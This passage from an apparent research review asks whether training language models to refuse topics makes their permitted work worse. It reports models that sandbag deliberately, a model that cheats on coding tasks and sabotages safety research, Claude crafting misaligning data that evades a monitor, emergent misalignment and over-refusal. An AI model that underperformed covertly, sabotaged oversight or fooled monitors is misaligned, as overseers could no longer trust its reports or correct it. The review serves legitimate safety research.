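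A successful recovery can mislead too, because ordinary models also improve with training. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform unless they saw a password. A second team tried to identify those two. At first it could study the models' answers, try different prompts and measure their internal activity, but not train them. It judged one of the five models correctly, and the only one it called fit for release was an underperformer. That model had learned to imitate a weaker one, so its mistakes looked natural.

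Training on a single correct example of a task restored full performance in both underperforming models, although the team ran out of time to try this on one of them during the contest. The same training also raised the scores of some honest models by about 10 points. Even with training allowed, the second team classified only two of the five models correctly.

Training can also exaggerate how much skill a model was hiding. One of the underperformers scored 13 points higher on a set of hacking puzzles when it saw its password, but about 35 points higher after training on one worked solution. To correct for this, researchers could give the same training examples to a version of the model that never had the avoidance training, and subtract its gain. If the avoiding model gained 20 points on sensitive prompts and the other version gained 8, only the 12-point difference would suggest hidden skill.

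Taylor and colleagues also tried training the models not to refuse. Refusals fell almost to zero, but performance on most tests got worse. The researchers warn that if a developer trains away only explicit refusals, the model might learn to underperform without saying so, as in the chemistry example. This is still a conjecture, since the contest's underperforming models learned to underperform by copying a weaker model, not by losing their refusals.

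It is also possible to recover hidden skill without changing the model's weights. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compared a model's activations when it was performing well with its activations when it was underperforming, and found a direction *v* that separated the two. They then replaced the activation's position along that direction with *t*, its usual position when the model performs well:

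*h* → *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *t v*

Here *h* is the activation, and *v* has length 1. In eleven password-locked models, this intervention recovered between 94% and 101% of the lost performance on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning did. In one model that the researchers examined closely, accuracy barely changed until the activation was about 60% of the way to its new position, and then rose sharply, so a weaker intervention would have made the skill look lost.

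This method could be useful for studying avoidance because it needs only two to five pairs of examples. Matched prompts would supply these, with the neutral wording as the example of good performance. But a direction found in a model instructed to do badly didn't work on a model trained to do badly. Researchers would therefore have to find a new direction for avoidance training, and there may be no single direction to find.

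Researchers deliberately weakened the models in all these experiments, and such models can be unusually easy to repair. In a typical case, researchers trained a model to sandbag on certain questions, then fine-tuned it on another model's pirate-style answers to simple, unrelated questions. The model kept talking like a pirate but stopped sandbagging. This may be because the pirate answers came from a model that wasn't sandbagging, and the training passed on that behavior along with the style. Underperformance that arises naturally may be harder to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their models had learned to give good answers whenever the password appeared, which may have made those answers easier to recover.

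Recovery also does not reveal the cause, since a few good examples could help either a model that had learned to avoid the subject or one that had merely lacked practice. Only a comparison with a model that never had the avoidance training can show whether that training suppressed the skill.

### Reading intent into a low score

Much of this research is about sandbagging, a term that can imply more than the evidence supports. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues told models to answer questions incorrectly if the correct answers might provide dangerous information. The models did so, but answered correctly under other instructions. The researchers presented this as a warning about the reliability of capability tests. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) reply in *Lessons from a Chimp* that the result doesn't rule out a more ordinary explanation, which is that models tend to follow instructions.

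Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers were impressed when the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but they didn't work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and analysed every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers were prompting the signs without realising it.

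Summerfield and colleagues argue that the scheming literature has some of the same faults. It relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions and uses words that imply beliefs and intentions. One study of models playing chess, for example, counted an unexpected move as hacking the game because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but the model might also have been playing badly. Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible, and they accept that a model's written reasoning can be suggestive. They want researchers to state what an innocent explanation would predict and then test it.

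The password-locked experiments hold up fairly well against this criticism, because the password shows that the skill is present and nobody has to guess at a motive. A claim that a model is underperforming deliberately is much harder to defend, even when the model writes down its reasoning.

A result from a later study of anti-scheming training illustrates the difficulty. The researchers had trained OpenAI's o4-mini not to misbehave covertly, and it didn't sandbag in any of 600 samples from a question-answering test. After further training to improve its capabilities, it sandbagged in 14. If the samples were independent, the 14 cases would fall either all before or all after the further training by chance only about once in 8,000 tries. But in many of the 14, the model tried in its reasoning to work out what the test's designers wanted, and it seems to have wrongly concluded that they wanted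 a low score. It underperformed on purpose, but apparently to do what was expected of it. The researchers left the result out of their paper because they hadn't had time to check it thoroughly.

This result is a good reason to include a control. If capability training can lead a model to do worse on purpose, a drop in quality after refusal training might be unrelated to the refusals. The result isn't evidence that avoidance training causes covert underperformance, because the extra training was meant to improve the model's abilities.

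### A direct experiment

The most direct test would be to train a model to refuse one topic openly and then grade its work on other topics. Kim and Kim came fairly close, but had no version without safety training for comparison. A fuller experiment would use three copies of the same model. Researchers would leave one unchanged, train another to refuse questions about a harmless subject it already knows well, such as beekeeping, and train the third on something neutral, such as quiz questions about rivers. Both trained copies would get the same number of examples, with replies of the same length, because refusals are short and training on any short replies could make a model's later answers thinner.

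All three copies would then do the same set of permitted tasks, at different distances from beekeeping:

| Task | What it shares with the avoided topic |
|---|---|
| Write a payment script for a beekeepers' club | A word, but no relevant knowledge |
| Explain how wasps build their nests | Closely related knowledge |
| Explain how to raise silkworms | Some related knowledge |
| Write a payment script for a football club | Almost nothing |

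At each distance *d*, the effect of the refusal training is the difference in quality between the two trained copies, on tasks that both attempted:

*E*(*d*) = *Q*(neutral training) − *Q*(refusal training)

Suppose the untouched copy scores 80 out of 100 on the beekeepers' script, the copy with neutral training scores 77, and the copy with refusal training scores 70. A simple comparison before and after refusal training would show a loss of 10 points. But 3 of those points seem to come from extra training of any kind, which leaves 7 attributable to the refusal training.

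Comparing tasks would help identify the cause. If the beekeepers' script gets worse and the football club's doesn't, mentioning bees is enough to lower the quality of the work, as the theory of shared internal representations predicts. If quality falls by the same amount on every task, the training has probably damaged the model in general or made it play a more evasive character. If the copy refuses to discuss wasps but does good work whenever it answers, the problem is ordinary over-refusal.

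Researchers would need to repeat the whole procedure several times, because two training runs with the same data can produce somewhat different models. Grading 10,000 scripts from one set of copies would measure those copies precisely, but it wouldn't show whether another set would behave the same way. If a gap kept appearing, they could train all the copies on a few good scripts for beekeepers and see whether the gap closed.

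An experiment that teaches refusal only by imitation can't test the effect of rewards. A second version should add reinforcement learning that rewards the model for answering permitted questions, with a grader that reads the code without running it. If covertly weak scripts appeared only in this version, the rewards would be a more likely cause than the refusal training.

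## Experiments on narrow fine-tuning and its side effects

Nobody appears to have published the beekeeping experiment or a close equivalent. The closest research is on narrow fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on one narrow kind of example. Since early 2025, researchers have done this many times and checked for side effects, often finding them on tasks with no obvious connection to the training. But most of them trained models to do something bad or to stop refusing, which avoidance training doesn't do.

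### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported the experiment that gave emergent misalignment its name. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, on 6,000 examples in which a user who seemed inexperienced asked for ordinary Python code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, according to figures from Evans that The Decoder published, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans recalls asking the model which historical figures it would invite to dinner. It listed leading Nazis and gave detailed reasons for each.

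The researchers used two comparison datasets to narrow down the cause. When they kept the same requests but removed the security holes from the answers, the misalignment disappeared, so training on code was not enough to produce it. When they kept the insecure answers but had the user ask for flawed code for a computer security class, the misalignment mostly disappeared too. It apparently came from training the models to give users flaws they hadn't asked for and didn't know about. The number of different examples also mattered, since models trained on only 500 showed little misalignment.

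These training examples are covert underperformance, since GPT-4o could write secure code. Betley and colleagues therefore trained a model to underperform covertly and found that it became malicious in other contexts. The worry about avoidance training is that covert underperformance would be the side effect of training a model to refuse. The experiment shows that training a model to do one task badly can change its wider conduct, but it doesn't test whether training a model to refuse can make its other work worse.

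Other experiments have produced bad work as a side effect. Evans describes one in which Anthropic trained a Claude model in realistic coding environments, some of which allowed cheating, and the model learned to cheat. When the researchers then had it help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that training a model to cheat on real coding tasks made it more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. In both cases, however, the training rewarded a kind of dishonesty that open refusal doesn't involve.

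The original result also varies between models. Evans says that weaker models showed much less misalignment after the insecure-code training, possibly because they didn't understand why it is bad to give someone code with an undisclosed security hole. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a replication in which the classroom version gave no visible protection. Models trained on the ordinary insecure code gave misaligned answers between 1.8% and 5.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8% for models trained on the classroom version. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so this difference may be due to chance, but the replication did not show the large gap seen in GPT-4o. The classroom comparison is important evidence that a model learns from what an answer implies about the assistant. If the result doesn't replicate in other models, there is less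 reason to expect honest refusals to be safer than false excuses.

Answer length can distort these experiments as well. Rao, Gong and colleagues (*An Emergent Mirage*, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, which misaligned it, and then on sound advice. About 40 sound examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and a second round of risky advice didn't bring it back. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. The beekeeping experiment would need training replies of matched length for the same reason.

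### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model. They first reproduced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice misaligned GPT-4o slightly more than absurdly wrong advice. They then used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's internal activity before and after the training, and found ten features that strongly controlled the misalignment. Amplifying the most powerful one, which they named the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment.

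This supports the theory that fine-tuning can change the character a model plays, which is one of the ways avoidance training might lower quality. But another of the team's results counts against the idea that refusal training gives a model a bad character. The researchers repeated their experiments on versions of the models that had never been trained to refuse. After fine-tuning on bad answers, these versions were about as misaligned as the ordinary ones. After reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, they were substantially more misaligned. If learning to refuse made a model generally evasive or hostile to users, one would expect the ordinary versions to become more misaligned than the others.

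In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why training doesn't produce a model that is bad at only one thing. They reached this narrow solution by penalising changes to the model's behaviour elsewhere. Without the penalty, training arrived at a broad solution, which fitted the examples better and was less sensitive to small disturbances. Refusal training may also have a broad solution that is easier to learn than the narrow one. The obvious candidate is refusing more often, so this finding is at least as much a reason to expect over-refusal as to expect poor work.

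Some researchers doubt that the insecure-code model acquired a bad character. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the model lost its inhibitions and moved back towards being a plain predictor of text. If so, the experiment is about removing restraint and has little bearing on training that adds it. But a model without inhibitions should also answer harmful requests more readily, and Rao and colleagues found no strong change when they gave their misaligned models a standard test of such requests. Their models had learned from financial advice rather than code, so the result may not apply to the insecure-code model.

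*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) explains misalignment by how similar a prompt is to the training examples, without appealing to the model's character. The researchers measured how far the original model's activations for each of 822 prompts were from the average for the training examples. After training, the closer prompts received more malicious answers. The correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset (−1 would be perfect). This probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one prompt, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that gave the best result. Changing the format of the training examples but not their content, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as code, cut misalignment by about half on average.

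Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, found a similar dependence on format. They trained a small Gemma model on racist answers to questions about photographs of faces. The most lightly trained version had an average misalignment score of 39 out of 100 on unrelated questions with pictures, but only about 1 on questions without pictures, close to the original model's score. An investigator who tested that version only with text would have missed the spillover.

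If the side effects of avoidance training are also strongest on tasks similar to the training examples, they should rarely appear in code, because developers mostly teach refusal with questions put to a chatbot. A model trained not to discuss Falun Gong should then do worse in a conversation about Chinese religion than when writing a Falun Gong payment script, which has little in common with the refused questions besides the name.

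The two explanations conflict on whether emergent misalignment has one internal cause or several. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona active in every misaligned model they examined. Li and colleagues looked for a shared direction in other models and found that the direction produced by training on insecure code had almost nothing in common with the one produced by training on bad medical advice. In one model, removing the insecure-code direction worsened the misalignment caused by the medical advice. The teams used different models and methods, so the question is still open.

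Another possible cause is training a model to contradict its own beliefs. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that this can misalign the model, and that training on a false fact does less harm when the text describes a world where the fact is true. Some avoidance training may misalign models in the same way, for example by teaching a model to reply "I have no information about that" when it has plenty. The experiment used false facts rather than false excuses, so the comparison is only suggestive.

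*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each harmful training example contributed to emergent misalignment, and found that removing examples based on those estimates could greatly strengthen or weaken the effect. By analogy, a few dishonest refusals could have a disproportionate influence in a dataset of mostly honest ones.

### Removing refusals on one topic

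Changes to refusals can spread between topics as well. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq and colleagues tried to stop two models with 7 billion weights, Mistral and Qwen, from refusing requests on one topic while leaving their other refusals alone. A company might want this for a medical chatbot, for example. The researchers collected the model's refusals on the chosen topic and trained it to make them less likely. The training minimises a quantity called the loss, which for each refusal is:

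*L* = (2/*β*) × log(1 + *R*ᵝ)

Here *R* is the refusal's probability in the model being trained divided by its probability in the original model, and *β* is a positive constant. As the refusal becomes less likely, *R* and the loss both fall. Once *R* is close to zero, the loss can barely fall further, so training has little more effect on the model, which helps to limit damage. The formula doesn't specify what the model should write instead of refusing.

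One of the two experiments used the topic "safety", a broad category of 637 requests drawn from public tests of harmful prompts. The table gives the percentage of test requests that Mistral refused before this training, after it, and after a version that included a retain set. The retain set contained refusals on the other topics and ordinary requests with helpful answers.

| Topic | Original | Safety refusals removed | Removed with a retain set |
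|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (the target) | 94 | 37 | 41 |
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 10 | 69.5 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Medical and legal | 46 | 17 | 26 |
| Privacy | 28 | 9.5 | 18 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 96.5 | 94 |

Refusals fell by about 57 percentage points on the target topic and by just as much on cybersecurity and bias, which the training was not meant to affect. Qwen's refusal rate fell from 98% to 18% on the target topic, from 93% to 13% on cybersecurity, and from 100% to 62% on bias. When the researchers targeted cybersecurity instead, the change spread less. Mistral's refusal rate fell from 67% to 6% on cybersecurity and from 94% to 64% on safety, but barely changed on most other topics.

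The retain set fully restored Mistral's refusals on cybersecurity but recovered less than a third of the refusals lost on bias. This result depended partly on the training method. When Mushtaq and colleagues instead fine-tuned Mistral on another model's answers to requests Mistral had refused, and added a retain set, it refused 96% of the bias requests, almost as many as the original model.

To test whether they could predict the spread, the researchers computed a direction for each target topic in an early layer of the original model and compared it with the activations for the other topics. In Mistral, the safety direction overlapped with every other topic, while the cybersecurity direction overlapped mainly with safety. The spread followed the same pattern, as one would expect if topics share internal representations. But this compares only two targets, and "safety" is so broad that many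 of its requests may fit equally well under the other topics.

The unlearning hardly changed the models' scores on the MMLU exam. Mistral's fell from 59.1% to 58.0%, and Qwen's from 71.7% to 71.5%. The drops were small partly because the researchers selected a saved version of each model whose score on five MMLU subjects had fallen by less than 3%. Their fine-tuning method lowered Qwen's overall score further, to 65.5%. The training answers for that method came from SmolLM, a much smaller model, so Qwen may have learned some of SmolLM's weaknesses along with its willingness to answer.

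Mushtaq and colleagues mainly measured refusals, so most of their results can't show whether the models' work got better or worse. For example, after the safety unlearning, Qwen's refusal rate for harmless requests on XSTest fell from 51.5% to 10.5%. The model therefore attempted about 41 more of every 100 such requests, but the researchers didn't report how good the additional answers were. An investigator looking for covert underperformance would want to grade those answers.

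One of their failed attempts is more directly relevant. When they first tried to remove Qwen's safety refusals by training a small set of added weights, the model produced what they call code-based refusals, and they had to retrain all its weights to get it to comply. This may have happened because the loss penalises only the refusals in the training set, so a refusal in a new form can lower the loss as effectively as a helpful answer. The weak answers that Taylor and colleagues warned about would be another such form. In this case, though, the researchers noticed that the model was still refusing.

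### Models trained never to refuse

Developers sometimes train a model to comply with every request, mainly to measure its dangerous capabilities without refusals interfering. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a 2026 study by researchers in the MATS and Anthropic fellowship programmes, tested five of these "helpful-only" models, three of them versions of Claude and two versions of Qwen. Jinx, one of the Qwen versions, recommended crimes and said it wished for world domination. The helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much less often, and in those it usually said it wished for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. The helpful-only version of Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful requests.

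Most of the five models also kept helping with harmful requests when instructed to refuse, though they could follow other instructions. The researchers then trained their own helpful-only models on examples of compliance and reproduced many of these problems. Fine-tuning on the same amount of harmless data didn't cause severe misalignment, so the examples of compliance were responsible. When the researchers also trained the models on a written description of a consistent helpful-only character, most of the problems shrank. This fits the theory that side effects depend on the character a model learns, as well as on which requests it refuses.

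The study also tested permitted work, which is rare in research on narrow fine-tuning. In one test, a user described a bereavement or a breakup and then asked an unrelated question. Standard models almost always offered sympathy as well as an answer, while many helpful-only models just answered. A user who saw only that reply could not tell that training had made the model less sympathetic.

Another test used simple arithmetic. The researchers gave each model a goal, then showed it information suggesting that a high score would interfere with that goal. The helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 underperformed much more often than the standard version, which often recognised the situation as a test and rejected the premise. The other existing helpful-only models underperformed about as often as their standard versions, or less often. Training aimed at harmful requests can therefore change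 whether a model tries its best at arithmetic. However, this was sandbagging rather than an unintended loss of quality, because the model put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy in its written reasoning. The training had also removed refusals rather than adding them.

Qwen's developer trains its models not to answer questions that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. One of the two Qwen versions had its refusal mechanism disabled and no longer refused these questions, but it often gave answers that strongly favoured the party and played down human rights concerns. A reader who didn't know the subject could mistake such an answer for a complete one, as with the three paragraphs about Tiananmen Square's monuments. The slant may not be a side effect of the refusal training, as it could come from the pretraining text or from separate training in what to say about politics. Still,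 the result shows that removing refusals on a topic doesn't guarantee good answers about it.

### Side effects that data checks miss

Inspecting training examples in advance may not reveal their side effects. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested one such check at Anthropic. They instructed Claude to write training data that would misalign a small research model but pass a monitor similar to those the company uses. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. Because Claude was trying to beat the monitor and could practise against it, the result is weak evidence of how often harmless-looking data causes damage by accident. But the screening methods tested in *Knowingly Wrong* also failed to identify the more damaging of two sets of false facts, neither of which was designed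 to evade detection. Polite refusals would probably look even less suspicious than false facts.

The effect of training examples can also depend on what else is in the dataset. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on examples of gaming a task's scoring rules, each with an instruction that asked for this behaviour. When they tested the model with the same instruction on unrelated questions, 6.7% of its answers were misaligned, about the same as before training. When they added ordinary answers with a normal instruction to the training data, the rate rose to 15.7%. With the normal instruction, the model behaved no worse than before, so a routine test would have missed the change.

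Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Suppose the strength of the unwanted behaviour is *a* + *b*, where *a* is the part the model associates with the kind of task and *b* is the part it associates with the trigger, here the unusual instruction. In the bad examples, the task and the trigger always appear together, so training requires only that *a* + *b* = 1. Many combinations satisfy this, and the model tends to put most of the weight on *a*. The ordinary examples involve the same kind of task without the trigger or the behaviour, so they require *a* = 0. That leaves *b* = 1, so the behaviour now appears with the trigger on other tasks too.

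Avoidance training often has a similar structure, because developers mix refusals on one subject with ordinary answers on others. The contrast teaches the model that the subject is the reason to refuse. A retain set adds to the contrast, so it could protect other subjects while strengthening whatever the model has learned to do when the avoided subject comes up. If the model has learned to do poor work as well as to refuse, it could do worse on permitted tasks that mention the subject while its general test scores stay the same. This is an extrapolation from Clarke and colleagues' result, and they didn't test it.

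### Training a model to avoid a topic

In the closest existing study to the beekeeping experiment, *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) investigated how an attacker could secretly make a model censor harmless subjects, such as a political party or an occupation. They trained four small models to refuse requests about a chosen subject and to answer the same requests about comparable groups. The models refused roughly 90% of requests about the chosen subjects but only about 2% of requests on unrelated ones, and they did well on a general test of helpfulness. Strong avoidance of one topic therefore need not cause widespread over-refusal. However, the main results cover refusals, helpfulness and safety, not the quality of permitted work close to the avoided subject.

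Other studies provide some of the missing evidence. *PsychoSafe* (2026) fine-tuned a model to refuse in a psychologically informed way. Its MMLU score fell by about 4 points, but its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, rose by 3. Changes that small and in opposite directions could come from almost any fine-tuning. Kim and Kim found that repeating an opening phrase across the training answers, even a neutral one with no safety language, led to more refusals of harmless requests than training on explanations alone. Like answer length, a repeated phrase can affect a model regardless of the phrase's meaning. Taylor and colleagues found that models from a project that trained underperformance on one task also scored 8% below the original model on another.

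No published study appears to have trained a model to refuse a harmless topic and then graded its permitted work on nearby tasks. Experiments on emergent misalignment can't substitute for such a study, partly because of how researchers score them. A grader looking for malice would find nothing wrong with a polite, friendly and badly written payment script. Wang and colleagues' grader did not count code as misaligned, and they replaced incoherent answers with new ones before scoring. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it was reasonably coherent. These choices are sensible in a study of malice, but they exclude some of the answers that would show a decline in quality.

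The replication of the insecure-code experiment shows that misalignment and quality can change separately. Before fine-tuning, the model scored about 93 out of 100 for coherence. Models trained on ordinary insecure code scored the same or slightly higher, even though some of their answers were misaligned, while models trained on the harmless-looking classroom version scored lower, between 85 and 91. Coherence is a crude measure of quality, since an insecure script can be perfectly coherent.

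Al Mamun and colleagues' design could test for covert underperformance with only a small addition. Their training data already includes requests that differ only in the group they mention, and test requests written the same way would serve as matched prompts. The models still answered about one in ten requests on the avoided subjects, and a blind grader could compare those answers with the answers about other groups. The requests that the models answered may be unusual, so the researchers would also need permitted tasks that mention the subject only in passing, such as writing a payment script for the political party's website.

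## Quality before and after safety training, unlearning and refusal removal

Researchers have also looked for lost quality by testing a model before and after a change in what it will discuss. They have done this with safety training, the unlearning of dangerous knowledge, and techniques that remove refusals from a finished model.

Any loss they find may be general, affecting the model's work on everything, or local, mainly affecting tasks close to the avoided topic. Almost any further training can cause a general loss, but a local one would suggest that avoidance has spread. To tell them apart, researchers need to test tasks at different distances from the topic, as in the proposed beekeeping experiment, but most studies have used only distant ones.

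### The safety tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, reported some of the largest losses. They started with s1.1-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which gave harmful answers to 60% of the harmful questions in their test. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. Each refusal followed a short, fixed piece of reasoning in one version of the data and long reasoning in the other. The table gives percentages.

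| Test | Before | After short refusals | After reasoned refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 40.0 | 13.3 | 30.0 |
| GPQA (PhD-level science) | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 |
| MATH-500 (math problems) | 91.6 | 48.8 | 87.4 |
| Average of the three | 63.4 | 32.5 | 56.3 |
| Harmful answers | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |

The small set of short refusals lowered the model's score by about 31 points, to below the 40.8 average of the ordinary Qwen model from which other researchers had made s1.1-32B. This erased the entire gain from reasoning training.

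It isn't clear that learning to refuse caused this. The short examples also taught the model to stop thinking almost at once, which would hurt its performance on competition math. Huang and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on equally short reasoning about harmless questions. Length may not be the full explanation, though, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better balance between safety and ability.

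Results from two other models suggest that gains in safety don't fully explain the loss. After training on the reasoned refusals, LIMO32B fell from 49.5% to 41.4% on GPQA, a science benchmark, while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. A DeepSeek model trained on the same data lost only 1 point on GPQA, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. The reasoned refusals came from a larger DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues conjecture that training text does less damage when it resembles what the model would write anyway.

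In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) tested a method that trains a model on replies it writes during training. The method uses two copies of the model, one of which is frozen. The frozen copy sees a plainly harmful request, which it would refuse. The other copy sees the same request disguised as, for example, a scene for a film, and writes its own reply. Training then moves the second copy's probability for each token towards the probability the frozen copy would give that token. The older method generates the refusals once, in advance, and trains the model to imitate them.

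Imitation training reduced the general ability of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b much more than the new method did. After imitation training against disguised requests, the model scored below 10% on each of three general tests. In a separate experiment on resisting sycophancy, imitation training lowered its scores by 15 to 35 points per test, while the new method kept them within about 7 points of the originals. Some of the collapse in the first experiment may have come from the model openly refusing ordinary exam questions, since imitation training also made it over-refuse much more.

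*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss of general performance. That now looks too strong. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, report better safety with no loss of general reasoning in models with between 1.5 billion and 671 billion weights. They define the tax as:

*T* = max(0, *J*(before) − *J*(after))

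Here *J* is the model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks. At each training step, their method computes two sets of weight changes, *g*ₛ for safety and *g*ᵣ for reasoning. If the two partly oppose each other, so that *g*ₛ · *g*ᵣ is negative, it removes the conflicting part of the safety change:

*g*ₛ → *g*ₛ − (*g*ₛ · *g*ᵣ / |*g*ᵣ|²) *g*ᵣ

For a small enough step, the remaining safety change can't lower the reasoning score. This protects only the skills that the reasoning examples exercise, mainly math, coding and other subjects with checkable answers. A model could show no tax by this definition and still write worse answers about permitted subjects close to the refused ones, because *J* doesn't include them.

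The same is true of the other two studies. Huang and colleagues tested math and science, and Han and colleagues tested math, science and the ability to follow instructions. Han and colleagues call their own set of tests narrow and note that it leaves out code and conversation. These experiments can therefore measure a general loss but not a local one.

One example in *Safety Tax* comes close to covert underperformance. When asked for the Spanish equivalent of the "f word", the original model reasoned its way to the correct verb. The version trained on reasoned refusals didn't refuse, but it gave other vulgar words instead. A single wrong answer could be chance, and the researchers tentatively attribute it to weaker reasoning in general.

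### Damage around unlearned knowledge

Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself, so a poor answer afterwards may reflect lost skill rather than covert underperformance. Unlearning research is still useful because it includes the best measurements of how far damage spreads beyond the chosen topic.

Much of this work builds on *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). WMDP is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy measure of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. According to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), Li, Pan and colleagues also proposed RMU, an unlearning method that lowers a model's WMDP score while maintaining its general ability. RMU disturbs the model's activations on hazardous text and is designed to preserve them on other text.

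Researchers usually check for side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that a model's score on the cybersecurity part of WMDP fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%. Some papers, including *ICCU* (2026), pool all the MMLU subjects into one score, which can hide a large loss in a single subject. If every subject had the same number of questions, a 40-point drop in computer security would lower the total by just 0.7 points. A drop of 0.8 points could therefore mean slight damage in every subject or severe damage in one closely related subject.

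The WMDP score can hide local damage too. The researchers behind *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) examined 128 of its cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 didn't test dangerous knowledge at all. A well-aimed method should leave the model able to answer those. If it guesses on the other 108 and keeps its original accuracy of 58% on the harmless 20, its score should be:

(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 30%

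A score below that would suggest that the method had also removed harmless knowledge. The same calculation for the model that started at 43.1% gives about 28%, slightly above its actual score of 26.5%. The researchers examined too few questions for such a small difference to prove anything, but it shows why a score near 25% isn't necessarily a success.

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, measured the local damage directly. They took keywords from the material a model was supposed to forget and had another model write harmless questions about them. They removed any question that the forgotten material could answer. A language model then graded the model's answers from before and after unlearning on a scale of 1 to 10. The table compares scores on these nearby questions with scores on MT-Bench, a broad conversation test graded on the same scale.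 The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Unlearning method | Nearby questions | MT-Bench | Nearby answers graded 1 | Average grade of the other nearby answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.8 → 4.5 | 7.3 → 7.0 | 46% | 7.4 |
| NPOGD | 7.3 → 3.7 | 6.7 → 6.0 | 32% | 4.9 |
| LLMU | 7.3 → 3.5 | 6.7 → 5.1 | 39% | 5.0 |
| GAKL | 7.3 → 2.3 | 6.7 → 5.5 | 75% | 6.1 |

With every method, answers on nearby topics lost 2.2 to 3.8 points more than MT-Bench answers did. The two tests use different questions, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large. The RMU model's MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.4%, but after unlearning dangerous biology, the model couldn't give a coherent answer to a question about how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry. These results are strong evidence that targeting one topic can damage permitted work on related topics while barely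 changing general scores.

Most of RMU's damage to answers on nearby questions would be easy to notice, however. Answers graded 1 were typically incomplete or gibberish, and the rest averaged 7.4, not far below the original 7.8. NPOGD and LLMU are more relevant to covert underperformance, because even their answers graded above 1 averaged only about 5. Both methods make a set of harmful answers about subjects such as drugs and weapons less likely, somewhat like avoidance training. But the grades don't show whether a mediocre answer admitted that something was missing.

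Ko and colleagues also looked for damage further from the unlearned topic. They trained another model to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly, and kept the ones it did answer badly. With RMU, 98.7% of the answers to the final set of questions received the lowest grade, while the original model averaged 7.7 on the same questions. That percentage doesn't measure how often users would meet such failures, because the questions were selected for failure.

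Repairing the damage was difficult. Fine-tuning the LLMU model on the known bad cases raised its average on nearby questions from 3.5 to 7.5, but it also brought back some harmful answers. When the researchers instead added bad cases to the retain set and repeated the unlearning, the average rose to 6.1 in the first round, fell to 2.4 in the second and recovered to 4.7 in the third. The model may have recovered quickly after fine-tuning because it still had the knowledge, or it may have learned the answers, since the researchers trained it on the questions they used to test it.

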